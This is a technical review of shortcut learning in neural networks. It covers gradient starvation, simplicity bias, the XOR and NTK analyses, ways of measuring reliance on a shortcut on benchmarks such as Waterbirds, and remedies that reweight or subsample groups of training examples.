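# Remedies for shortcut learning in neural networks, including pretraining on noisy labels

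## Why neural networks learn shortcuts

Shortcut learning is a neural network's tendency to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people later use the network. A standard example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a program that uses only the background sorts most of them correctly but fails on a duck in a field. Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" in 2020, according to the literature review in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). The same review describes a model that judged whether one sentence implies another by relying on how many words they shared.

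### Training a bird classifier

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The bird classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score, positive for a waterbird and negative for a landbird. A feature is any property the network can compute from the pixels, such as the colour of the background or the shape of the bill. The label is the correct answer somebody has attached to the photograph. The loss is a number that is large when the score and label disagree and close to zero when they agree by a wide margin.

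Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of photographs and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss fastest. It moves all the weights slightly that way, then repeats with the next batch. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), uses SGD to minimise the average loss over all training examples.

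That average covers only the collected photographs. If waterbirds appear mostly on water in the training set but against any background in use, the data shifts between training and use. The background is then a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but not in use. The bird's shape is the core feature because it predicts the label in both.

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs and the network can use only two features, the shape and the background. The shape always matches the label. If the background does too, a network can bring the average loss close to zero using either feature alone, so the loss does not distinguish a network that uses the background from one that uses the shape.

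Suppose the background now disagrees with the label on 50 photographs. The usual loss for two classes, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the magnitude of the score, taken as positive if the score has the right sign and negative if not. Before training, m is zero and the average loss is 0.69. A network that reads only the background does best with scores of plus or minus 2.94, which reduce the average loss by about 70 per cent, to 0.20. The 50 exceptions account for three quarters of the remaining loss. The network can remove that part by learning the shape or by memorising the 50 photographs individually. Networks do memorise some examples. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites work by You and colleagues, which found that a small subset of neurons was responsible for fitting such atypical examples.

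The network learns the background first, although the shape is the better predictor, because the background is easier to extract. Each photograph pulls on the score with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start. All 1,000 photographs pull the shape's weight in the same direction, for an average of 0.5. For the background, 950 pull one way and 50 the other, for an average of 0.45. If both inputs were equally strong, the network would learn the shape slightly faster. But the background fills much of the picture and a network can read it from colour alone, while the shape takes several layers of computation. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states that the network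 learns the shortcut faster early in training if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core feature and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. At 95 per cent agreement, the condition holds if the background is a little more than 1.1 times as strong as the shape.

Gradient training tends to use the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones, a general pattern called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form of it in 2020.

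### Gradient starvation

After learning a shortcut, a network often never learns the core feature fully, and the worked example shows why. As the background's contribution to the score grows, the margin on the 950 ordinary photographs rises to 2.94, and the factor that scales each photograph's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The loss depends on the features only through the score, so the same factor applies to every feature in the photograph. The gradient for the shape therefore shrinks along with the gradient for the background, although the network has not learned the shape yet. Averaged over all 1,000 photographs, the gradient for the shape drops from 0.5 to 0.095. With 10 exceptions instead of 50 it drops to 0.02, and with none it keeps falling towards zero.

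Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and a fraction q also has another, while the opposite class has neither. Say that every waterbird photograph shows water and one in ten also shows a webbed foot. Write α and β for how much the network has learned of the common and the rare feature, and z for the weight that carries both to the output. Then

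α′ = q·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))) + (1 − q)·z/(1 + e^(zα))

β′ = q·z/(1 + e^(z(α+β)))

where the prime marks the rate of change. The common feature α stands in the denominator of β′, so the more of it the network has learned, the more slowly β grows. It follows that β never exceeds q times α, provided it starts below that level. With q at one in ten, a network that is 99.99 per cent confident on a photograph showing only water is at most 72 per cent confident on one showing only the foot, though both are perfect evidence.

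The derivation depends on strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, so the same researchers also ran a test on real images. They brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained an ordinary deep network on these images. It correctly classified 100 per cent of the altered test images but only 43.2 per cent of the unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

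Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined the effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second: dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the first feature's strength and z₂* is the response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength overlap across examples, in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. In a small demonstration with points in a plane, they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, common regularisers and a different optimiser did not make the network use it again.

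In the worked example, however, the exceptions' share of the pull towards the shape grows from 5 per cent at the start to half of what remains once the network has fitted the background. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that in capable models this growing share can be enough to teach the core feature. Starvation therefore slows the learning of the core feature, but whether it prevents it permanently seems to depend on how many exceptions there are.

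### A proof for the XOR model

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a two-layer network through training from start to finish. Every example is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so the label is positive if they differ and negative if they match. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of examples. The remaining values are noise. The core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut because neither of the first two values alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. SGD trains both layers at once, on fresh examples at every step.

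The theorem covers the case where exceptions to the shortcut are very rare, with λ far below 1/log d. With high probability, a network trained with SGD then reaches nearly 100 per cent accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and nearly 0 per cent where it disagrees. This happens even with roughly the number of training examples that would be enough for the same kind of network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

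The proof splits training into phases. In a very short first phase, each neuron's shortcut weight takes on the sign of its output weight. The shortcut and XOR weights then both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about √d. Most of training falls in the last phase, when the margins on ordinary examples are already large. In this phase, the growth of the XOR weights is scaled by e^(−γ), where γ is the average margin, so the growing shortcut suppresses that growth exponentially. The proof thus shows gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features, without the near-linear approximation used in the 2020 proof.

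In an idealised version with a single neuron, if exceptions make up a fixed share λ of the data, the shortcut stops growing at a margin of log((1 − λ)/λ). For one exception in twenty this is 2.94, the level at which the background settled in the bird example. The XOR feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for one exception in twenty and 0.09 for one in a hundred, and eventually overtakes the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated small networks with 100-dimensional data. With enough exceptions, several of the ten neurons learned the XOR feature around step 500 while others kept the shortcut. They call this evidence preliminary, and there is no proof yet for the full network.

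### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table with an entry for every pair of examples, which records how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Two photographs with similar water have a large entry, since a step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. The table's eigenfunctions are separate patterns of output across the examples, and a very wide network trained with squared-error loss fits each pattern at its own speed. The error left in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63 per cent of the error remains in the slow pattern when 1 per cent remains in the fast one.

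In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derived these patterns for a linear network trained on clustered data, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns that line up with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. They also keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, the weight on a cluster's pattern is πμ/(σ² + πμ²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With μ and σ² both at 1, a cluster with 47.5 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and a cluster with 2.5 per cent gets 0.02. With no variance the two weights are equal, so the imbalance in the trained network depends on both the cluster sizes and the variance within clusters.

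Researchers disagree about what causes shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues attributed it to the tendency of cross-entropy to maximise the margin. Lim and colleagues show that strongly penalising the size of a linear network's scores prevents margin maximisation, but pushes the network towards the squared-error solution, which still relies on the shortcut.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues measured how closely a labelling aligns with the top eigenfunctions in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. One test set was Waterbirds, a benchmark in which 95 per cent of training birds stand in front of the matching background. On average, the shortcut labelling aligned better than the true one. With cross-entropy, the difference was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 over five runs, so its sign is uncertain. With squared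 error, it was 0.018 with a spread of 0.008.

Their comparison of starting weights is more suggestive. On pictures of dogs and cats in which 95 per cent of the cats and 5 per cent of the dogs were dark, ResNet-18 without pretraining depended on colour. The pretrained version depended more on the animal, and the true labels aligned better with its top eigenfunctions throughout training. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains dogs and cats, so its weights already encoded the core feature. Pretraining does not always prevent shortcut learning, however, since the network that still favoured the shortcut on Waterbirds was also pretrained.

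### Compression and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the bits needed to state a rule, and the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. For N examples the total is L + N·D, where L is the length of the rule and D the average correction per example. A simple rule has a small L, an accurate one a small D. With few examples L dominates and the simple rule wins. The switch to the core feature comes at

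N = (L_core − L_shortcut)/(D_shortcut − D_core).

In the bird example, correcting the background rule takes 0.29 bits per photograph, while the shape rule needs no correction. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to state (an illustrative figure), the switch to it comes at about 7,000 photographs. If the background were right 99 per cent of the time, the switch would come at about 25,000.

Marty and colleagues tested this on small coloured images of handwritten digits. They estimated the length of a rule from the number of examples a network needs to learn it. When colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time and shape always did, networks used colour if the training set was small and shape if it was large. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

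More training data can also make shortcut learning worse. In another set-up, the shape predicted the correct label only 85 per cent of the time, and each image carried one of 100 watermarks that determined which label each colour indicated. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape. Those trained on much more data relied on the watermarks and colour instead, a strategy that would fail wherever the watermarks changed.

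This account fits the XOR result. As exceptions vanish, the amount of correction the shortcut needs falls to zero, and the switching point moves away without limit. The account also does not depend on the details of gradient descent. This may count in its favour, because *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites findings that gradient-free optimisers also tend to find simple solutions. Gradient starvation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tests so far cover only small networks and toy images, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, whereas real networks blend them and shift gradually.

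### Three cases that call for different remedies

A network may fail to recognize a duck in a field because it never learned the duck's shape, because it learned the shape but gives it too little weight, or because shape and background predicted the label equally well in the training data.

*The core feature was never learned.* Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this can happen however many good features are available. If a threshold on one input separates the classes, then under their conditions a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on that input alone, even if other inputs would classify everything correctly with a curved boundary. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) looked for the missing feature in a ResNet-18 trained on images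 that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, where the digit always matched the photograph's class. They kept the network's features fixed and fitted a new linear classifier to recognise the photograph in images where the digit no longer matched. Accuracy peaked at about 45 per cent, against about 90 per cent for a network trained on the photographs alone. With ten classes, this is well above chance, so the network had learned something about the photographs, but no new final layer could recover the rest. In one version of the test, training from epoch 64 to epoch 256 lowered accuracy by 8 points.

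*The core feature was learned but not used.* The network has the features, but its final layer weights them badly, as with the separate groups of neurons in the XOR simulations. Refitting the last layer can then work well. Deep Feature Reweighting does this, and it assumes that the network has already learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification. Tsoy and Konstantinov's test is a practical way to check whether it holds in a given network.

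*The training data does not show which feature is the core one and which is the shortcut.* *Gradient Starvation* retells a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network can reach zero loss on the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem, which they call underspecification, in many areas of machine learning, where models that performed equally well in training performed differently in use. The book contains enough information to learn chess, so a remedy could make the network learn both rules, but the book doesn't show which rule to trust when they conflict. That information has to come from outside the book, as new examples, knowledge of which feature is the shortcut, or an assumption.

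The training data can even favour the shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, shape agrees with the training label 75 per cent of the time and colour agrees 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Pezeshki and colleagues found that standard training reached 91.1 per cent accuracy on the training data but 23.7 per cent on a test set with the colours mostly reversed. Better optimisation of the average loss would not have helped, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

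The cases overlap. The stacked images fit both the first and the third, because the digit and photograph always matched in training and the network also learned the photographs poorly.

### Where a remedy can act

Reweighting the training examples gives more influence to those that don't fit the shortcut, provided there are some and someone can find them. Just Train Twice looks for them on the assumption that a network learns the shortcut first. Changing the inputs, for example by swapping backgrounds, makes the shortcut less predictive or harder to detect. Changing the loss can keep the gradient from vanishing after the shortcut fits the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the squared score and raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, though they tuned the penalty on the test conditions. Refitting the last layer changes how the network weighs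 its features, but not the features themselves.

The remaining things to change are the labels and the starting weights. Altering the labels changes what the network can fit early in training, though under some conditions label noise provably strengthens a shortcut. Changing the starting weights affects which features are easy to learn, as the dogs and cats example suggests. Noisy-label pretraining changes both. It first trains the network on partly wrong labels, then uses the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the correct ones.

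## How reliance on a shortcut is measured

Researchers measure a network's reliance on a shortcut by breaking the link between the shortcut and the label. They shuffle or remove a feature and see how far accuracy falls, or they compare accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label to accuracy on examples where it does not. An ordinary test set does not show this reliance, because the shortcut usually predicts the label there as well as it did in training.

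### Randomised-feature accuracy

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined the shuffling test for problems with two classes. For each test example, it replaces a set S of input features, such as all the background pixels, with those of a randomly picked example, and leaves the label and other features unchanged. S then keeps the same distribution of values but carries no information about the label. The S-randomised accuracy is the share of these altered examples that the network classifies correctly.

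When the classes are equally common, a network that uses only S scores 0.5 after S is shuffled, and a network that ignores S scores the same as before. Shah and colleagues concluded that a network depends on S alone only if it scored 0.5 after they shuffled S and its score did not change after they shuffled everything else.

Shah and colleagues also computed an S-randomised AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve comes from ranking the test examples by score and moving a threshold down the ranking. At each threshold, precision is the share of examples above it that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives above it. The area is 1 if every positive ranks above every negative, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random and half the examples are positive. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it does not fall when shuffling merely moves all the scores up or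 down together, whereas accuracy can. Finally, they compared the distribution of scores before and after shuffling, which would reveal a feature that affects the network's confidence but not its answers.

### Slab data and domino images

The test is easiest to interpret when the features and their difficulty are known exactly. Shah and colleagues built a dataset like this in which each example is a list of 50 numbers and each number is one feature. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating intervals along the number line. A feature's simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, a five-slab feature four and a seven-slab feature six.

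In one dataset, a linear feature and 49 five-slab features each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, depending on the type of network. Shuffling all the slab features at once left the AUC at 1.00 and barely changed the scores. The same kinds of network reached 100 per cent accuracy with the slab features once the linear feature was removed, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. Networks also did not rely on seven-slab features when a five-slab feature was available, so reliance depends on how simple a feature is relative to the others. Changing the optimiser or the activation function made no difference.

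The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear feature was unrelated to the label in a tenth of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent, while the seven-slab features still predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. The chosen networks scored 94 to 95 per cent on ordinary test data and just under 50 per cent when the linear feature was shuffled.

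One test used images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had a 0 above a car and the other a 1 above a truck. The digits came from MNIST and the photographs from CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. Across three pairings of digits and objects, four image networks had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.54 with the digits shuffled and 1.00 with the photographs shuffled. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test with two models and found accuracies of about 48 per cent with the digits shuffled and 99.9 per cent with the photographs shuffled.

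The starting weights can change this result. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slab features alone, then replaced a slab feature it did not use with a linear feature and trained it again. The retrained network used both kinds of feature. When they started the second round of training from an equal mix of the already trained weights and random ones, this advantage largely disappeared. With a larger random share, the network used only the linear feature.

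### What a score between 50 and 100 per cent means

Suppose that a classifier with two equally common classes makes no mistakes on ordinary test data. It follows feature S on a fraction a of inputs and other features on the rest. After S is shuffled, it is right half the time on the first part and always right on the second, so its accuracy is

a/2 + (1 − a) = 1 − a/2.

An accuracy of 64 per cent then means that a is about 0.72. *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features* (Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar accuracy, 64.2 per cent, on slab data after noisy-label pretraining. The calculation assumes balanced classes. If only a quarter of the photographs showed waterbirds and every background matched its bird, a network that used only the background would still score 62.5 per cent after the backgrounds were shuffled, because most birds would be landbirds and most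 shuffled backgrounds would show land.

When the digits in domino images are shuffled, half the images get a digit from their original class, and the network classifies these correctly. In the other half, the digit and photograph conflict, and the fraction a is exactly the share of these images for which the network's answer matches the digit. Because there are only two classes, its answer matches the photograph for the rest. The fractions for the digit and the photograph therefore add up to 1, and the accuracies with each one randomised add up to 150 per cent.

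With three or more features, this simple reading can fail. For example, every waterbird photograph might show water, a webbed foot and a flat bill, while no landbird photograph shows any of them. If a network answers "waterbird" only when it finds all three features, shuffling any one of them lowers its accuracy to 75 per cent, because half the waterbirds lose that feature. Each feature's fraction is 0.5, so the three add up to 1.5. A network that takes a majority vote among the features scores 100 per cent whichever one is shuffled, because the other two outvote it. Its fractions are all zero, although it uses only these features. In the XOR model, shuffling either of the first two values gives 50 per cent, so the fractions add up to 2.

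Real networks combine features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The fraction a is therefore a convenient summary of how a network behaves when features conflict, but it doesn't describe how the network computes its answer.

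### Unfamiliar inputs and fragile networks

Shuffling creates images unlike any in the training data, such as a 0 above a truck. The training data does not determine which rule to follow when the rules conflict, so the result shows only which rule the network learned.

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the network is fragile. If it has memorised many training images, any unfamiliar combination may cause errors, whether or not the shuffled feature had been helping it. With domino images, the 150 per cent total provides a check, because a lower total means that the network also makes mistakes when the two halves agree. In one of Vashisht and colleagues' results after noisy-label pretraining, the total is only 142 per cent, which implies errors on about 8 per cent of images without any conflict. If they had only shuffled the harder half, these errors would have looked like reliance on it.

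### Groups and the Waterbirds benchmark

Another approach sorts the test examples by label and shortcut, without changing the features. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, called each combination a group, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A large gap between average and worst-group accuracy is the usual sign of a shortcut.

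Waterbirds is a dataset for measuring how much a classifier relies on a shortcut, in this case the background of an image. Its images combine birds cut out of photographs in one collection, using outlines that came with it, with scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds appear on a matching background, while the test set has half of each kind of bird on each background.

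| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 95% match | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Training, 100% match | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

The counts in the middle row come from Vashisht and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues made their own 100 per cent version by deleting the 240 mismatched images, so results reported under the same dataset name can come from slightly different training sets.

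The balanced test set makes the measurements more precise. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land. At a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the 642 in the balanced set. Balancing also changes the average accuracy, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data when they reported it. A network that used only the background would score 95 per cent with these weights and 50 per cent without them.

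With standard training, the network had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent on new images, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0 per cent. It had classified every training image correctly, including those in the smallest groups, which suggests that it had memorised many of the exceptions.

Vashisht and colleagues divided the images more coarsely, into an in-group of birds on matching backgrounds and an out-group of birds on mismatched ones. Comparing accuracy on the two groups shows directly how much the network depends on the match, but each group mixes 2,255 landbirds with 642 waterbirds. A program that always answers "landbird" therefore scores 77.8 per cent on both groups, even though its worst-group accuracy is 0.

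The table below gives the scores, in per cent, of several imaginary classifiers on the Waterbirds test set. The last column is an average that weights each group by its share of the training set, in which 95 per cent of the birds appear against a matching background.

| Rule | In-group | Out-group | Worst group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "landbird" | 77.8 | 77.8 | 0 | 76.8 |
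| Background only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.0 |
| Background only, but "landbird" for a random 30% of water scenes | 93.4 | 23.4 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Bird's shape, without errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The third rule raises out-group accuracy by 23 points and lowers in-group accuracy by less than 7 points, without using any information about the bird. A higher out-group score therefore does not prove that a network has learned the core feature, especially if the network also answers "landbird" more often than before. Worst-group accuracy reveals this rule's failure, but it does not distinguish between the first three rules. It is best to report accuracy for each of the four groups separately.

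### Other group tests

In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the task is to classify a person's hair as blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Of the 162,770 training images in Sagawa and colleagues' version, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest group. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 94.8 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent.

In MultiNLI, a language model must decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradicting sentences often used negation, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became a shortcut for contradiction. Dividing the examples by label and by whether they contain a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, implied sentences with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Average accuracy on MultiNLI was 82.5 per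 cent, and accuracy on the worst group was 65.7 per cent. In CivilComments, the model must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, such as a religion.

These tests cover only shortcuts that somebody has already identified and labelled. For example, the MultiNLI groups would not reveal a model that judged sentences by how many words they shared. A low score can also occur because a small group is hard to classify or has too few examples to learn from. The remedy that works best on one benchmark does not always work best on another.

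### Removing or swapping the shortcut

If a network fails on a waterbird in a forest, one can remove the forest and see whether the network then recognises the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by placing the test birds from Waterbirds on a plain grey background. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on several versions of the data, starting each time from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They reported worst-group accuracy in per cent.

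| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

When the backgrounds were removed, the network trained only on matching backgrounds recognised the birds almost as well as the other networks did. It had learned good features for the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the background the target and the bird the shortcut, so the result is not simply due to a bias towards backgrounds.

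The network in the last row was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned from that training that water goes with waterbirds. It still lost 20 points when scenery appeared, and scored close to the network trained with a 95 per cent match. Some of the loss attributed to a shortcut may therefore come from unfamiliar or distracting scenery. Comparing the two networks group by group would help to separate these causes, because a learned shortcut should lower the score on mismatched birds much more than on matched ones.

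Removing a feature can also introduce a new cue. In the domino images, a black rectangle in place of the digit may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out that a network could therefore still base its answer on the empty half.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) replaced the digit in each domino image with one from the other class and kept the label, which avoids leaving an empty space in the image. The digit then conflicts with the label in every image, so a network that follows only the digit gets them all wrong. Shuffling the digits would have left its accuracy at 50 per cent. If the network makes no errors on ordinary images, its error rate after a swap equals the fraction a.

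All these tests require a feature that one can isolate. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) proposed a measure without this requirement for large models trained on varied photographs. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, they applied it to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They split images into coarse patterns and fine detail, gradually blended one of these from an image of another class into the original, and added up the changes in the model's score. The measure is the model's sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Making the activation function smoother raised it from 1.59 to 2.42 in a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, while an earlier measure that blended whole images stayed at about 0.31.

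This measures simplicity bias in general and cannot be used to tell whether a particular coarse pattern is a shortcut. In Chang and colleagues' tests, models with a stronger bias towards coarse patterns often performed better on shifted data, so a high value is not necessarily bad.

### Features that a network represents but does not use

The shuffling results above do not show that a network has failed to learn the harder feature. Researchers test for that with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the network's internal activations. Tsoy and Konstantinov's refitted final layer was such a probe.

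Yunis tested which part of domino images, which pair a digit with a photograph, small networks relied on by swapping the photographs. The networks were trained in successive rounds. After each round, Yunis identified the three input directions that each weight matrix outside the final layer amplified most, and prevented later networks from using them. The first networks followed the digit almost without exception, and swapping the photographs did not affect them. Later networks relied increasingly on the photographs, and swapping these eventually caused errors on more than 60 per cent of images. Their ordinary test error also rose. In larger networks, the procedure did no better than training several networks from different random starts.

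The probe combined the middle-layer activations of five networks and distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1 per cent accuracy in early rounds and 69.3 per cent in late ones. Information about the photographs was therefore present in networks whose answers did not depend on them, but the evidence that the networks had learned it is weak. Yunis warned that the figures are probably too high, because the probe was nearly as large as the original network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained only on digits reached 61.4 per cent accuracy on the photographs after they refitted its last layer. The network and set-up were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a probe can come close to 65 per cent using features unrelated to cars or trucks.

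Such a comparison can also provide good evidence that a network has learned a feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made dominoes with a 0 or 1 on top and a 7 or 9 below. A network trained on dominoes whose halves always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 0 per cent, because it followed the top digit whenever the halves conflicted. After they refitted its last layer on balanced groups, it reached about 99 per cent, against 92.5 per cent for a network trained only on the top digits, so it had learned something about the lower digits beyond what any digit classifier would provide. With photographs in the lower half, there was no such advantage when the halves always matched, but when 1 or 5 per cent of the training images were mismatched, the refitted layer classified the photographs almost as accurately as if the network had trained on them alone.

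*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same refitting step to compare the features that different training methods produce. On natural datasets, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose linearly with ordinary accuracy before refitting. A network that does well on the usual test therefore tends to have good core features, even if its final layer gives them too little weight.

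*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks kept the shortcut in their internal features even after they had learned the core feature well, and that the final layer's weights on the shortcut stayed stable. Detecting the background in a network's activations with a probe is therefore not evidence that the network misclassifies birds on mismatched backgrounds.

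## Remedies that rebalance groups of training examples

Rebalancing methods change how much each training image counts, so that a shortcut such as the background in the Waterbirds dataset stops predicting the label. Some need a person to label the background of every training image, while others estimate which images the shortcut would mislabel.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training image by 1/p_g, where p_g is the share of the training set that belongs to the image's group. Every group then has equal weight in the total loss. The table shows the result for Waterbirds, with the weights scaled to average 1.

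| Group | Training images | Weight per image | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 56 |

A classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5 per cent. After reweighting, those 240 images count for half of the total, so the classifier does no better than guessing, and training no longer favours the shortcut, even at the first step. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, balancing the groups would cut the average pull on the background's weight from 0.45 to zero and leave the pull on the shape's weight at 0.5.

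Subsampling balances the groups by discarding images. It keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each other group, then trains on these 224 images with the ordinary average loss. Averaged over the random choice of images, the objective is the same as in reweighting. With large networks, subsampling often works better than reweighting, even though it uses less than 5 per cent of the data.

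### How large networks defeat reweighting

Reweighting gives more weight to errors on small groups, so it has little effect on a network that makes no training errors. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the test images in the worst group, blond men. The widest networks fitted every training image and misclassified more than 60 per cent of that group, although their average error was lower. They had memorised the blond men in the training set rather than learning to classify new ones. On Waterbirds, with classifiers built on fixed image features, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent for a small classifier and 42.4 per cent for those large enough to fit all the training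 data.

The form of the loss explains why the weights lose their force. When the margin m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. A waterbird on land is weighted about 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land, and log 62 is 4.1, so a margin 4.1 larger on the waterbird offsets the extra weight. If the network can fit all the data, its margins keep growing with further training, and a difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. For linear classifiers, weighted and unweighted training provably approach the same maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary.

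To show why this classifier may use the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model in which each example has a core feature, a shortcut and a long list of random numbers. The random numbers say nothing about the label, but they differ between examples, so the model can use them to memorise single examples. Memorising makes the weights larger, and the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest weights that still fits the data. A model that uses the shortcut only has to memorise the exceptions, and the squared size of its weights is at most

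γ₁² + γ₂·n_min/σ²,

where n_min is the number of exceptions, σ² measures the strength of the random numbers and the γs are constants. In this model the core feature is noisy and misleads on a fixed fraction of all n examples. A model that uses it has to memorise those, so its squared size is at least γ₃·n/σ². If exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is cheaper.

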